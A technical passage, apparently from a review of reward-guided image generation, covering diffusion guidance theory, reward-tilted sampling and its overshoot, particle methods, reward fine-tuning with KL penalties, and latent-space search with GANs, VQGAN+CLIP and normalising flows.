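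The theorem assumes a linear denoiser, which amounts to modelling the data as a single normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. With a suitable guidance strength, written 1/λ, a round that starts from the average x̄ produces images with the average

μ + Σ∇r(x̄)/λ

If the rounds settle at a point x*, this expression must return x* itself, so ∇r(x*) = λΣ⁻¹(x* − μ) within the subspace. That is the condition for a maximum of

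r(x) − (λ/2) (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

So guidance maximises the reward minus a penalty for distance from the average training image. The penalty for moving a distance u in a direction where the data have variance v is λu²/(2v), so it is large when v is small. Moving the cat texture by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1,250λ, while moving the shape by the same amount adds only 0.125λ. With weights of 1 for shape and 100 for texture, the reward minus the penalty is highest when each feature moves by 1/λ standard deviations. Plain ascent on the same scorer moved the texture by 50 standard deviations and hardly changed the shape.

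Stronger guidance means a smaller λ and a weaker penalty. The theorem requires λ to be larger than L, a measure of how quickly the reward's gradient changes. A linear reward's gradient never changes, so L is zero and the user can make the penalty as weak as they like. The theorem also assumes a concave reward, which has no separate peaks to get stuck on, but neural network rewards are rarely concave. A single normal distribution is also a poor model of photographs. Its samples look like the blurred blends that Santurkar and colleagues used as starting images.

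Guo and colleagues tested the theory on 65,536 points in a random 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, using a nonlinear denoiser with about 15 million parameters. Without guidance, a sample's component outside the subspace was on average 3.9% as long as its component inside. They chose a reward that depended mainly on directions outside the subspace. Guiding with the raw gradient moved samples much farther from the subspace than guiding with the gradient taken through the clean estimate. The reward levelled off below its maximum, as expected from the penalty.

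They reached the maximum by also training the denoiser on its own guided samples after each round, and they prove that this works under similar assumptions. But the retraining removed the penalty that had kept the samples close to the training data. The samples left the region of that data, and the error outside the subspace grew with either kind of gradient.

The group also guided Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts drawn from the ImageNet classes. The reward came from a ResNet-18 image classifier whose last layer they had replaced with random weights, so it didn't represent any recognisable quality. The reward rose over several rounds and then levelled off, and stronger guidance took it higher. The pictures changed from realistic photographs with detailed backgrounds to increasingly abstract, stylised images. They didn't turn into noise, which suggests that the diffusion model was restraining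 the search. But the group didn't compare this method with using the raw gradient on images, so we can't tell how much of this came from differentiating through the clean estimate. Even with a generator, optimising a meaningless reward can move images a long way from ordinary photographs.

### Curved manifolds

The set of real images is curved, so Theorem 1 doesn't carry over exactly. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1. When the noise is heavy, the possible clean images are spread around the whole circle and vary equally in both directions of its plane, so the denoiser lets through the part of the gradient that points off the circle as easily as the part along it. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the possible images occupy a short, nearly straight arc, and the denoiser weakens the off-circle part to about 0.5% of the strength of the part along the circle. Only the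 part that points out of the plane is blocked at every noise level.

*Harpoon* (2026), a paper on tabular data, proves that guidance points along a curved manifold if the denoiser projects exactly onto that manifold. This condition holds in the limit of vanishing noise.

In *Denoising as Projection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid differentiating through the denoiser. They take the raw gradient step first and then denoise the result, so the denoiser can correct the step. If the data lie on a flat surface, any offset from it is multiplied by 1 − ε at each step, whatever the reward. With ε = 0.1, about 0.5% of the offset remains after 50 steps. For a smooth curved manifold, they prove that the denoiser differs from a true projection by at most a constant times σ|log σ|, where σ is the noise level.

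At least one sampling step therefore comes close to a point where no small move along the manifold would raise the reward, up to an error that depends on the noise. This guarantee applies only at low noise, to samples already near the manifold, and it doesn't ensure that the final sample is such a point. The experiments covered artificial problems and robot planning, not images.

A flow map is a network that takes the noisy image x_t from any stage of sampling directly to the finished image. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward on that image instead of on the blurry clean estimate, which filters the reward gradient more exactly. If every finished image lies on a smooth manifold, a small change to x_t can move the finished image only along that manifold. Multiplying the reward gradient by the flow map's transposed Jacobian therefore removes the off-manifold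 part at every noise level, as the same operation does when optimising the inputs of a GAN. Diffusion Posterior Sampling approximates this method by replacing the flow map with a single large sampling step.

Huang and colleagues also tried leaving out the Jacobian, which saves memory. They used the image generator FLUX and a reward that combined CLIP with three preference models, and measured accuracy on GenEval, which uses object detectors to check whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. Accuracy was 0.668 without guidance. With guidance, using 100 network evaluations, it was 0.766 without the Jacobian and 0.800 with it. Generating many images and keeping the one with the highest reward gave 0.758 with 128 evaluations, so guidance without the Jacobian was hardly more accurate than selection. Guidance without the Jacobian reached higher rewards but tended to produce visible artefacts.

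Leaving out the Jacobian sometimes works better. In a task that enlarged small photographs of dogs to four times their width and height, leaving it out improved the FID from 29.5 to 25.5. The reward in that task measured only how closely the result matched the small original when shrunk again. Real images already score well on that reward, so its gradient is less likely to lead away from them.

### When the denoiser is wrong

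Most of these guarantees assume an exact denoiser, but strong guidance takes samples to where a trained denoiser is least reliable. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) points out that nearly all noisy training images lie at a distance of about σ_t√(D − n) from the data manifold, where n is the manifold's dimension. Guidance can change this distance and push a sample into regions where the denoiser had little training data. The denoiser's errors then build up over later steps and appear as false textures and colours.

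Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, find that it also matters what the network predicts. Many diffusion models predict the noise in x_t and calculate the clean estimate from it:

x̂_0 = ( x_t − σ_t · predicted noise ) / √a_t

Computing the clean image from the predicted noise multiplies any error in the prediction by σ_t/√a_t. This factor is 99 when a flow model's x_t is 99% noise and 1% image. Computing the clean image from a predicted velocity multiplies errors by at most 1, and predicting the clean image directly doesn't multiply them.

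Lee and Lee trained identical small networks on points near two crossing lines, embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions, and guided the sampling with a classifier. They counted a sample as on the manifold if it was within the distance that covers 95% of the real points. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of samples were on the manifold when the network predicted clean data, 21.5% when it predicted velocity and 0.5% when it predicted noise. Guidance may not explain the whole difference. Lee and Lee cite an earlier comparison in which image generators trained directly on pixels had an FID (lower is better) of 372 when they predicted noise and 8.6 when they predicted clean images.

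They also guided large image generators towards 143 species of bird, using one classifier for guidance and another to check the results. When the checking classifier recognised about 26.6% of the images as the right species, the FID against real photographs of that species was 32.9 for a model that predicts clean images, 34.7 for one that predicts velocity and 38.1 for one that predicts noise. The velocity and noise models share an architecture, but the clean-image model is larger and works directly on pixels, so its better FID may have other causes.

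With stronger guidance, the noise-predicting model had higher classifier accuracy than the clean-image model (29.6% against 26.0%), but its FID was still worse (36.7 against 30.6). Many of its birds had the same pose and a plain dark background. It would have ranked first on accuracy alone. Of 17 papers on guidance methods that Lee and Lee surveyed, only two used a measure that could detect images leaving the manifold.

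## Sampling in proportion to reward, and why it overshoots

To judge whether guidance has gone too far, as with Lee and Lee's repetitive pictures of birds, one needs a definition of how far it should go. The usual one is the reward-tilted distribution, which makes images more or less common according to their reward:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

Here p is the generator's own distribution, λ sets the strength of the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Increasing λ strengthens the reward here, but weakened it in Guo and colleagues' penalty. Tilting doesn't change the relative probability of two images with the same reward.

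Suppose one in 1,000 of a generator's images has a flaw that the scorer wrongly rewards, so that these images score 2 points higher than all the others. The flaw appears in about 0.7% of the tilted samples with λ = 1 and about 96% with λ = 5.

### The KL penalty

The tilted distribution is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Let q be any distribution of images that a guided or retrained generator might produce. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from the original generator:

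KL(q‖p) = average of ln q(x) − ln p(x), over images x drawn from q

It is zero when q equals p, and large when q often produces images that are very rare under p. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that p* maximises

average reward under q − (1/λ) KL(q‖p)

To see why, rearrange the definition of p* into ln p(x) = ln p*(x) − λ r(x) + ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

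( ln Z − KL(q‖p*) ) / λ

Z doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best q is p*.

Without the penalty, the best q would produce only the highest-scoring image. Sampling from p* can preserve much more variety. For example, if a generator's outputs follow a bell curve with variance v, and the reward rises linearly with slope g, tilting shifts the curve by λgv without narrowing it. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) divides most existing methods into those that try to sample from p* and those that look for its peak, and warns that both kinds can raise the reward with meaningless noise.

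Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use the same penalised objective to describe how developers train generators on a reward. They point out that steering a frozen generator by the reward alone omits the KL penalty. Exact guidance samples from p* and so would include the penalty, but the commonly used approximations do not.

### One possible image in place of all of them

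At a noisy image x_t, exact guidance follows the gradient of ln h(x_t), where

h(x_t) = average of exp(λ r(x_0)) over every clean image x_0 that could lie behind x_t

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large image generator, and Dandapanthula and Boffi cite a proof that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards. In practice, the sampler draws k possible final images and averages over them. When k is 1, as it often is, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the push is λ times the reward gradient for a single image.

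This shortcut counts all single draws equally, whereas the exact gradient of ln h is an average of reward gradients that weights each possible image in proportion to exp(λ r). For example, the reward r(x) = −(x − a)² is highest at the target a, and its gradient is steepest far from a, where the reward is lowest. Single draws push too hard because they give full weight to these steep gradients, which count for little in the exact average.

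Dandapanthula and Boffi work out the result for a generator whose outputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. They assume very small sampling steps and a noise schedule that makes the final image independent of the starting noise. We write s for λv, the reward strength times the variance.

| | Share of the distance from μ to a that the mean moves | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
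| Exact tilting | 2s / (1 + 2s) | v / (1 + 2s) |
| One-sample guidance | √(πs) · e^(−s) · erfi(√s) | v · e^(−2s) |

The function erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of e^(u²) from 0 to z. Three values of s show how the two methods diverge.

| s | Mean, exact | Mean, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
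| 5 | 91% | 116% | 9% | 0.005% |

The shortcut causes little error when the reward is weak. At s = 1 the mean overshoots the target, and at s = 5 the remaining variance is about 2,000 times too small.

The overshooting samples score better on average than the correct ones. If v and λ are both 1 and the target lies three standard deviations from the mean, the average reward is −10 without guidance, −1.33 with exact tilting and −0.19 with one-sample guidance. But the KL divergence from the generator is 2.2 with exact tilting and 5.8 with one-sample guidance, so the samples move much farther from what the generator normally produces for a small gain in reward.

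Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, because the samples gain reward by becoming less faithful to the generator's distribution. But the reward is a simple curve with one peak, exactly where it should be. The error comes entirely from the sampler, so a more accurate or more robust scorer wouldn't help.

The error depends on the shape of the reward. With a linear reward and the same generator, the gradient is the same for every possible image, so the weighting makes no difference and a single draw gives the exact push. With the quadratic reward, the average one-sample push equals the push from scoring the one-step clean estimate, so scoring that estimate, which is a common method, overshoots in the same way. The flow-map method of Huang and colleagues, which scores one deterministic final image, never moves the mean past the target. But with v and λ both 1, it moves the mean 96%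 of the way to the target and leaves only 0.2% of the variance.

Drawing more images helps only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that samples produced using k draws differ from those produced using one draw by at most a constant times √(ln k), so going from 8 draws to 4,096 only doubles this limit. The error in the one-sample push also grows with distance from the target, so a few extra draws can't correct it when the target is far away.

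### Damping the guidance

In this example, the one-sample push is too strong by a factor of exactly 1 + 2λV_t, where V_t is the variance of the possible final images behind x_t. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore replace the constant λ with

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λV_t), where V_t = v t² / ( t² + (1 − t)² v )

and t falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). When λv = 1, guidance starts at a third of its full strength and reaches full strength at the end. The damping costs no extra computation. It gives exact tilting for this quadratic reward if the generator's outputs are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction. For a real image generator, v is a setting that the user has to tune.

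A lower constant λ doesn't have the same effect. When exact tilting leaves a third of the variance, it moves the mean 67% of the way to the target, while a constant λ that leaves the same variance moves it 77% of the way.

Many practical noise schedules leave some dependence between the starting noise and the final image. Even with an exact average, such a schedule moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance, which partly offsets the overshoot.

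### Distant modes and best-of-n

Damping corrects errors within one mode, meaning one cluster of similar images. Guidance may also have to choose between modes. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider a generator that produces numbers in two equally common clusters, one around −μ and one around μ. The reward is 0 for positive numbers and −R for negative ones. Exact tilting picks the positive side with probability

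1 / (1 + e^(−λR))

which approaches 1 as R grows. Guidance from any finite number of draws picks it half the time, because the reward is flat on each side and its gradient is zero.

Best-of-n runs the sampler n times and keeps the output with the highest reward. It fails here only if all n runs end on the negative side, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation, it succeeded 50% of the time with one run, 74% with two, 93% with four and 99.6% with eight.

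This test is unfair to guidance because any method that relies on gradients would fail on a flat reward. A more general problem is that a single draw usually falls in the cluster that x_t is already heading for, so a distant cluster has little influence however high its reward. The exact average includes the distant cluster and gives it a large weight. When Dandapanthula and Boffi used a smooth reward instead, one-sample guidance did favour the better cluster, so the failure isn't always complete.

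Guidance partly failed in one of their tests, which used points spread evenly over 18 squares of a checkerboard and a smooth reward that peaked at one spot. The total variance of the samples was 0.46 with exact tilting, 1.93 with guidance using one draw and 1.40 with guidance using eight. Guidance left the samples too spread out because it didn't gather enough of them in the high-reward squares.

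Best-of-n doesn't sample from p* either. In the two-cluster example, it matches exact tilting only when 2^n = 1 + e^(λR), and with more runs it is too selective. But it can't take the search far from the generator. Every candidate is an ordinary output, so a flaw that occurs in one image in 1,000 can appear in at most n in 1,000 of the selected images. If no two candidates have the same reward, the KL divergence from the generator is

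ln n − (n − 1)/n

or about 1.8 for n = 16. The price is computation, since each further unit of divergence takes nearly three times as many images.

### Tests with FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi also guided FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. One reward was the average blue value of the pixels minus the average red and green values. Ordinary one-sample guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue image. With damping, the picture was still very blue but kept the artist and the warm candlelight. Another reward measured how much brighter a circle in the top right was than the rest of the picture. Ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene to brighten the circle, but damped guidance kept the welder.

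Like the quadratic reward, these two rewards are simple formulas with no hidden mistakes to exploit. But the pictures don't show that the overshoot in the normal-distribution example caused the damage. Nobody can compute the exact tilted distribution for FLUX.1, and with a large enough λ it might also consist of flat blue images. The comparison uses four images per setting, and the damping varied between prompts. The sampler also rescaled every guidance gradient to the same length, so λ doesn't mean quite what it does in the theory.

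The table gives results for choosing between modes. The prompt described a roadside diner with a neon sign, and the reward came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text. Each number is the average probability the model assigned to the image clearly showing a neon sign with the word "ECLIPSE".

| Guidance | One image | Best of 2 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
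| one draw | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| eight draws | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| one draw, damped | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the reward it was supposed to raise. This looks more like failed optimisation than hacking, which is what Dandapanthula and Boffi call it. The runs with eight draws did better, but they also used half the guidance strength, so the extra draws may not be the reason. Choosing the better of two unguided images worked slightly better than generating one image with damped guidance. With 16 images to choose from, guidance made no clear difference.

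### Particle methods

Best-of-n finishes every image, including those that look unpromising halfway through. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with Feynman–Kac steering. The sampler works on k images, called particles, at once. At a few chosen steps, it scores each particle's one-step clean estimate. It then draws k particles at random from the current set, with better chances for high scorers, so promising particles tend to be duplicated and poor ones tend to be dropped.

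The weights in these draws must multiply to exp(λ r(x_0)) over the whole run. One way is to weight each particle by exp(λ × the rise in its reward since the last check), because the rises add up to the final reward. The samples then approach the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, and the method doesn't need the reward's gradient.

Singhal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four particles and the preference model ImageReward. Accuracy on GenEval, the object-detector test, rose from 0.510 to 0.629. SDXL, a generator about three times as large, scored 0.557 without steering. But best-of-4 reached 0.617, so most of the gain came from having four images to choose from.

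Their comparison with gradient guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 says more about hacking.

| Method | ImageReward (the target) | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.187 | 0.245 | 0.44 |
| gradient guidance | 0.668 | 0.245 | 0.45 |
| four particles | 0.898 | 0.263 | 0.54 |

Gradient guidance considerably raised the score it targeted but barely changed the other two. The particle method improved all three, as one would expect if it selects better images instead of following the target score's gradient to images that do well only on that score.

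In *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models Without Reward Over-Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) combine particles with tempering, which gradually brings the reward to full strength. They report that their method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling, matched or exceeded the rewards of generators trained to increase the reward, kept the images varied, and did well on rewards it hadn't targeted.

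A small set of particles can easily miss a rare kind of image. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a bottleneck when high rewards occur in a few separate places, and tries to solve it by choosing better starting noise. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that simple best-of-n selection achieved a higher reward than particles on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that they had already trained on rewards.

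### Training the generator on the reward

All these methods repeat their extra computation for every image. Training the generator's weights on the reward once avoids this, but it also lets the optimiser change the network that was supposed to constrain it.

In *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) train an image generator mainly on rewards. Their method, R0, also known as Reward-Instruct, starts from a pretrained diffusion model and trains it to produce images in a few steps by maximising several rewards, with some regularisation. It uses no training images and no loss that compares the outputs with those of the original model. They warn that without enough regularisation, the resulting images "resemble adversarial attacks on the reward models". Training a generator's weights against rewards can therefore still produce the adversarial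 images that using a generator was meant to prevent.

Luo and colleagues also examined earlier methods that combine a reward with a loss meant to keep the new generator close to the original. When they reimplemented one of these, Diff-Instruct++, the reward's gradient was much larger than the other loss's throughout training. Published images from such methods had repeated objects and stray text in the background. When they switched the reward to HPS v2.1, Diff-Instruct++ and a similar method collapsed and produced badly degraded images. So adding a penalty to the formula may have little influence on what the generator learns.

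R0 instead penalises the squared distance between the new and original weights, and varies the amount of randomness in sampling during training. With a single preference reward, the colours were still oversaturated. Luo and colleagues therefore used several rewards, scaling their gradients to equal size, and the pictures improved as they added more rewards. They assume that scorers all give good images high scores but make unrelated mistakes. This assumption is doubtful for scorers that both derive from CLIP, such as HPS and PickScore, and even separately trained networks can share adversarial examples.

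### What a KL penalty allows

Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning, which needs the reward's value but not its gradient. With GenEval as the only reward, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.98. The pictures contained the requested objects, but often had simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. With preference models as the reward, training tended to settle on a few favoured styles and colours.

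Adding a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward. But Liang and colleagues saw similar hacking with and without the penalty when they compared runs at similar rewards, though they give no measurements for this comparison. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays hacking. Training on GenEval and a preference model together gave richer scenes and delayed hacking further, but didn't prevent it in long runs, so they recommend stopping training early.

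In theory, a KL penalty should do more than cause a delay, because with a fixed λ the objective has a best solution, p*, and the reward should stop rising once the generator reaches it. But p* can itself be full of flawed images. In the example with a flaw in one image per 1,000, the flaw stays rare at λ = 1 but appears in most images at λ = 5. The penalty does not distinguish a flawed image from a good one that is equally rare and scores equally well. A low enough λ keeps the flaw rare, but it also prevents much of the genuine improvement.

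The penalty also does little to prevent a loss of variety. If a generator starts producing only one kind of image, which used to make up a share P of its output, and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is −ln P. Suppose 1% of its pictures had a plain background and now all of them do. The divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so at λ = 5 the penalty is 0.92 points of reward. If plain backgrounds raise the score by more than that, dropping all other backgrounds improves the objective. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) likewise attributes over-optimisation partly to this form of the KL divergence and partly to unreliable reward gradients.

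*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a method called DDRL, which reverses the divergence and penalises KL(data‖q) instead. The average now runs over real images, so the penalty becomes very large if the generator almost never produces some common kind of picture. The paper reports that DDRL's developers tested it with more than a million hours of GPU time and 10,000 human evaluations. DDRL still doesn't correct the scorer, but it greatly increases the penalty for dropping every detailed background.

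The ordinary penalty was more useful in other experiments than in those of Liang and colleagues. *PRDP* (2024) used a reward for visual appeal that didn't depend on the prompt. Training without a KL penalty led to similar images for every prompt, while the paper's own method, which includes one, kept the images matched to their prompts. The right strength for the penalty is hard to predict, though. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a setting that gave high-quality images with SDXL ruined the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which worked best at a setting 100 times smaller.

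Some newer methods change the penalty during training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports fewer blank white backgrounds with an adaptive KL penalty, while rewards stayed high. *GARDO* (2025) penalises only images whose rewards seem unreliable, using pretrained reward models to estimate the uncertainty. In its experiments, penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking. An ordinary KL penalty doesn't take the scorer's reliability into account, so it treats a move towards better images in the same way as a move towards images that the scorer gets wrong.

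## Searching a generator's codes: from GANs to VQGAN+CLIP

Instead of steering a generator's sampling, an optimiser can search its inputs. Each step changes the input z by ηJᵀ∇r(x), where J describes how the inputs move the image x = G(z), so the image itself moves by J times that:

x_new ≈ x + η J Jᵀ ∇r(x)

Gradient ascent on pixels follows the same formula without J Jᵀ. If a unit change of input moves the image a distance s in some direction, J Jᵀ multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by s².

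In the earlier cat and dog example, the classifier weights a fine texture 100 times as heavily as shape. Pixel-space ascent from the average dog to the average cat's score raises the texture from −0.01 to 0.03 and hardly changes the shape, so people still see a dog. Suppose instead that a generator makes the shape from one input and the texture from another, with each input scaled to match how much its feature varies. When the ascent changes these inputs instead of the pixels, J Jᵀ weakens the texture gradient as much as the denoiser did early in sampling, and the ascent ends at exactly the average cat.

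### Preferred images for neurons

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used such a search to see what individual neurons in a classifier respond to. Three of them had earlier written the paper on fooling images. Their generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, while also fooling a discriminator. They looked for the code z that maximised

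a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖

where a is the chosen neuron's activation and λ = 0.005. They also kept each number in the code between zero and an upper limit based on its values for real photographs. This limit substantially improved the images, so the generator alone was not enough.

The best images show whole objects, such as a table lamp, with natural colours and sharp detail. The group compared them by eye with images from an earlier pixel-space method, which used a total variation penalty and started from average photographs. The generator's colours and textures looked more realistic, except in faces of people and animals.

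A realistic image might reflect the generator's biases more than what the neuron responds to. To check this, the researchers trained three classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They altered the photographs by shuffling their quarters, swapping their colour channels or blurring them. For the altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred objects. The images therefore reflect what the classifier learned, but the test also shows that this generator can produce images unlike any photograph it was trained on.

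Codes from earlier, convolutional layers produced images with highly repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each number in such a code controls only a small area of the image, so nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. Image quality also tended to fall when they visualised networks with a different architecture from CaffeNet.

Different random starts often led to nearly the same picture, such as a close-up of a single cardoon flower against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to fix this with a three-part update:

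z_new = z + ε₁(R(z) − z) + ε₂ ∇ln p(y | G(z)) + ε₃ · noise

R denoises codes, so the first added term points towards more probable codes, by the same reasoning as Tweedie's formula. The second raises the class probability, and the third adds variety. The same update produces ordinary fooling images when it is applied to pixels instead of codes, with ε₁ and ε₃ set to zero.

A separate denoising network for codes barely helped. The version that worked turned the code into an image, encoded that image again, and used the new code as R(z). It produced varied, often nearly photorealistic images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 227 × 227 pixels. If ε₁ was too large, the images became generic and no longer showed the intended class.

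When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, many images were reasonable, but some were unrecognisable yet had high-scoring captions. Even together, the generator and the denoiser had not prevented fooling images. Both methods are no longer used, although diffusion guidance still adds a denoising term to a reward term.

### VQGAN+CLIP

In 2021, before diffusion models became dominant, a popular way to make pictures from text was to search the codes of an autoencoder called VQGAN. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Its decoder turns the grid back into an image. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe the method, which had been public since April 2021:

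1. Encode an image of random pixels to get a starting code. To edit a picture, encode that picture instead.
2. Decode the code into an image.
3. Take many random crops of the image, and flip, tilt or recolour them and add noise.
4. Compare CLIP's vector for each crop with its vector for the text, and average the results.
5. Pass the gradient back through CLIP and the decoder, update the code, and return to step 2. The published experiments used 400 rounds.

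The gradient from a single image is very noisy, and averaging over the crops steadies it. (Direct Ascent Synthesis later used a similar average with no generator at all.)

The pictures imitated painters and media well, but without further constraints they tended to be unstructured. The altered crops improved overall coherence, and tilting and shifting them reduced clutter and duplicated objects, but patches of unwanted texture often remained. Crowson and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the squared size of the code, which gave better structure and finer detail.

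A weak prior would explain these flaws. An autoencoder learns to rebuild images from their codes, but not which codes are likely. VQGAN's designers trained a second network to learn which codebook entries occur together, but VQGAN+CLIP leaves it out. The decoder can make each patch look like brushwork or foliage, but only the CLIP reward and the penalty influence how the patches fit together. The repeated fragments from convolutional codes in 2016 probably have the same cause. The reward may add to the problem because it compares every crop with the whole text, which favours images that repeat the subject.

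In a comparison on 12 prompts, people gave VQGAN+CLIP an average of 4.6 out of 5, against 3.3 for the best of three versions of competing generators. But the raters were told to put the match to the text above image quality, so the scores are weak evidence about realism. The search was also slow, taking 188 seconds per image, while GLIDE, a diffusion model, took about 10 on the same graphics processor.

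### One classifier, two searches

The clearest comparison between searching pixels and searching inputs uses normalising flows. A normalising flow is an invertible network with as many inputs as the image has values. It turns normally distributed noise into images, and running it backwards on any image gives the exact noise that produces it. The noise space is also called the base space.

*Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021) used flows to make counterfactuals, which are realistic images that show what would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory and the tests. Its experiments started from an image and ran gradient ascent until the classifier gave a chosen new class a probability of 0.99. They did this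 once on the pixels and once on the flow's input, with the same classifier.

| Images | Change of class | Classifier's accuracy | What changed when they searched the flow's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4 to 9 | 99% | the gap at the top closed into a loop |
| faces (CelebA) | not blond to blond | 94% | mostly the hair |
| chest X-rays (CheXpert) | healthy to enlarged heart | 86% | the centre brightened, so the heart looked larger |

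Ascent on the pixels reached the same probability with faint, unstructured noise. The two methods differed in the same way on a network that counts pedestrians in a shopping centre. The search through the flow raised the count by adding people to the scene, while ascent on the pixels made the network count people who weren't there.

Separately trained, simpler classifiers assigned the flow's images to the new class much more often. The ten images in the data set most similar to each of the flow's images also belonged to the new class more often. This second test partly measures how much an image has changed, because a photograph with only faint noise added is still most similar to the same images as before. The researchers used the extra classifiers as a substitute for human judges, so the tests don't directly measure what people see.

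In a toy problem, the data lay on a helix in three-dimensional space, so realism could be measured exactly as distance from the helix. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median distance was 2.34 after ascent on the coordinates and 0.01 after ascent on the flow's input.

The geometric argument uses the matrix J Jᵀ. Suppose real images fill a layer of thickness δ around the data manifold. The flow must squeeze noise with a width of about 1 into that layer, so a unit change of input moves the image only about δ across it. J Jᵀ then multiplies the off-manifold part of the gradient by about δ², or 0.0001 when δ = 0.01. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that this factor goes to zero as the layer gets thinner, if the flow's distribution is close to the data's. The proof covers only a single small step, and errors can accumulate over a long search.

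A trained flow can also misrepresent where the data lie. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, trained one on points from a curved surface with a hole in the middle. The flow represented the hole poorly, and gradient ascent on its input passed through it. Their method searches the codes of an autoencoder that also estimates its uncertainty, and penalises steps through regions with few training examples.

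### Limited range or full reach

The short code that keeps a GAN out of most of pixel space also prevents it from producing many real photographs. Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, attribute this to the network's design, biased training data and mode collapse, in which a GAN stops producing some kinds of image. This limit isn't perfect protection, since unusual codes can give unusual images. According to *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022), loosely constrained searches can make GANs produce images of classes that don't appear in their training data.

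*Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022) describes enlarging the code and using an invertible network as two common responses to the photographs missing from a generator's range. An invertible network can produce every real photograph, but also every image of static and every adversarial example. Ben-Hamu and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions, every image has exactly one starting noise. The network's range therefore can't keep the search near real images, and something else must. Asim and colleagues either penalise images to which the network assigns low probability or start the search from an image with high probability.

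A penalty on improbable images can favour a damaged image over the intact one. Ben-Hamu and colleagues used a flow model to score a 128 × 128 pixel ImageNet photograph before and after they blacked out a square in the middle. The score fell from 2.02 to 1.84 bits per colour value, and a lower score means a more probable image. Over 49,152 colour values, the difference is about 8,800 bits, so the model's density was about 2^8,800 times higher for the version with the black square.

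Flows trained on pixels may learn how neighbouring pixels vary together more than what an image depicts, so Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, trained a flow on an autoencoder's codes and added its log density to the objective. On handwritten digits, this gave clearly higher densities than two older methods. When the task was to change whether a face was smiling, the older method REVISE reached a slightly higher log density (−1,909 against −1,951) without the density term. Its images were far worse, however, with an FID of 443 against 124, so density under the flow was a poor guide to realism here too.

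### Editing a real photograph

Editing a particular photograph with a GAN shows the limits of the GAN's range. The first step is inversion, which means finding a code that reproduces the photograph. When Dombrowski and colleagues did this with a GAN trained on faces, one person's arm came out wrong and a detailed background changed, before they had begun to change the class. *Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) likewise finds that the methods available at the time produced images similar to the original photographs but not identical to them.

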